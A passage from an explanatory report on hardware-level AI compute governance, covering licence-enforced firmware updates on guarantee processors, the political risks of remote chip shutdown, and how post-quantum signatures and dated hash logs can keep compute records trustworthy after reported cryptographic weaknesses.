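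Updates can be voluntary if the guarantee processor only produces records, because its attestation shows which version it is running and a regulator can refuse records from an outdated one. If the processor also has to enforce new rules, someone needs a way to make owners install the updates. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that expire after a fixed time and specify a minimum firmware version. A chip without a current licence would stop working.

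With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. A shorter licence would reduce that period but make the owner more dependent on the issuer. The licences would not require an internet connection, since an operator could deliver them through a data diode, a one-way data link.

An issuer that can withhold licences can shut down other countries' chips. Ansari thinks the objection to this power is mainly political and expects many states to find it unacceptable for one party to hold it. The IAEA, by comparison, cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely. Requiring approval from several governments would spread the power, but Ansari finds no detailed design for such a system. Its designers would have to decide, for instance, what happens to a training run when one government doesn't respond.

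The parties could also guarantee owners a basic version of the rules that nobody can revoke, though chips would run slower under it. This would limit the issuer's power, but nobody could fix a security flaw in the basic version without the owners' cooperation. A system that only records what the chips did avoids most of these disputes.

### How long a signature lasts

A record of a model's training compute stays relevant for as long as developers keep building on the model, but the signature algorithm may fail sooner. If someone finds a way to work out private keys from public ones, they can forge records with any date, and a valid signature will no longer show that a record is real.

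This risk became more concrete on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies have moved their own switch to the post-quantum standards up to the first half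 of 2027.

Designers of signing hardware cannot tell from the statement whether it concerns the algorithms they use. For new devices, post-quantum signatures are the prudent choice. Petrie and Aarne had already recommended them in 2025 and pointed to work by the company zeroRISC on quantum-secure boot. These signatures are typically a few kilobytes instead of about 64 bytes, but Petrie and Aarne's design uses signatures sparingly, so the extra size would matter little.

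Existing chips are harder to fix. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners may have to replace the hardware if an algorithm built into it becomes obsolete. A firmware update could let a chip sign its receipts with a new algorithm. But the new signatures would be no more trustworthy than the old algorithm if the chip still relied on that algorithm and its old key to prove its identity and check firmware, because an attacker who could break the algorithm could impersonate the chip or install false firmware.

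Verifiers can protect existing records by putting their hashes in a dated public log and having a trusted body sign the records again with a post-quantum algorithm while the old signatures are still sound. Someone who later broke the old algorithm could forge a record dated 2026 but could not insert its hash into the log for 2026. This protection depends on the hash function, which quantum computers threaten much less than they do most older public-key signatures.

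However, signing again cannot restore lost secrecy. If the public-key encryption that protects a cluster's session keys is later broken, anyone who recorded both the key exchange and the traffic could recover those keys and read the weights and data the chips sent each other.
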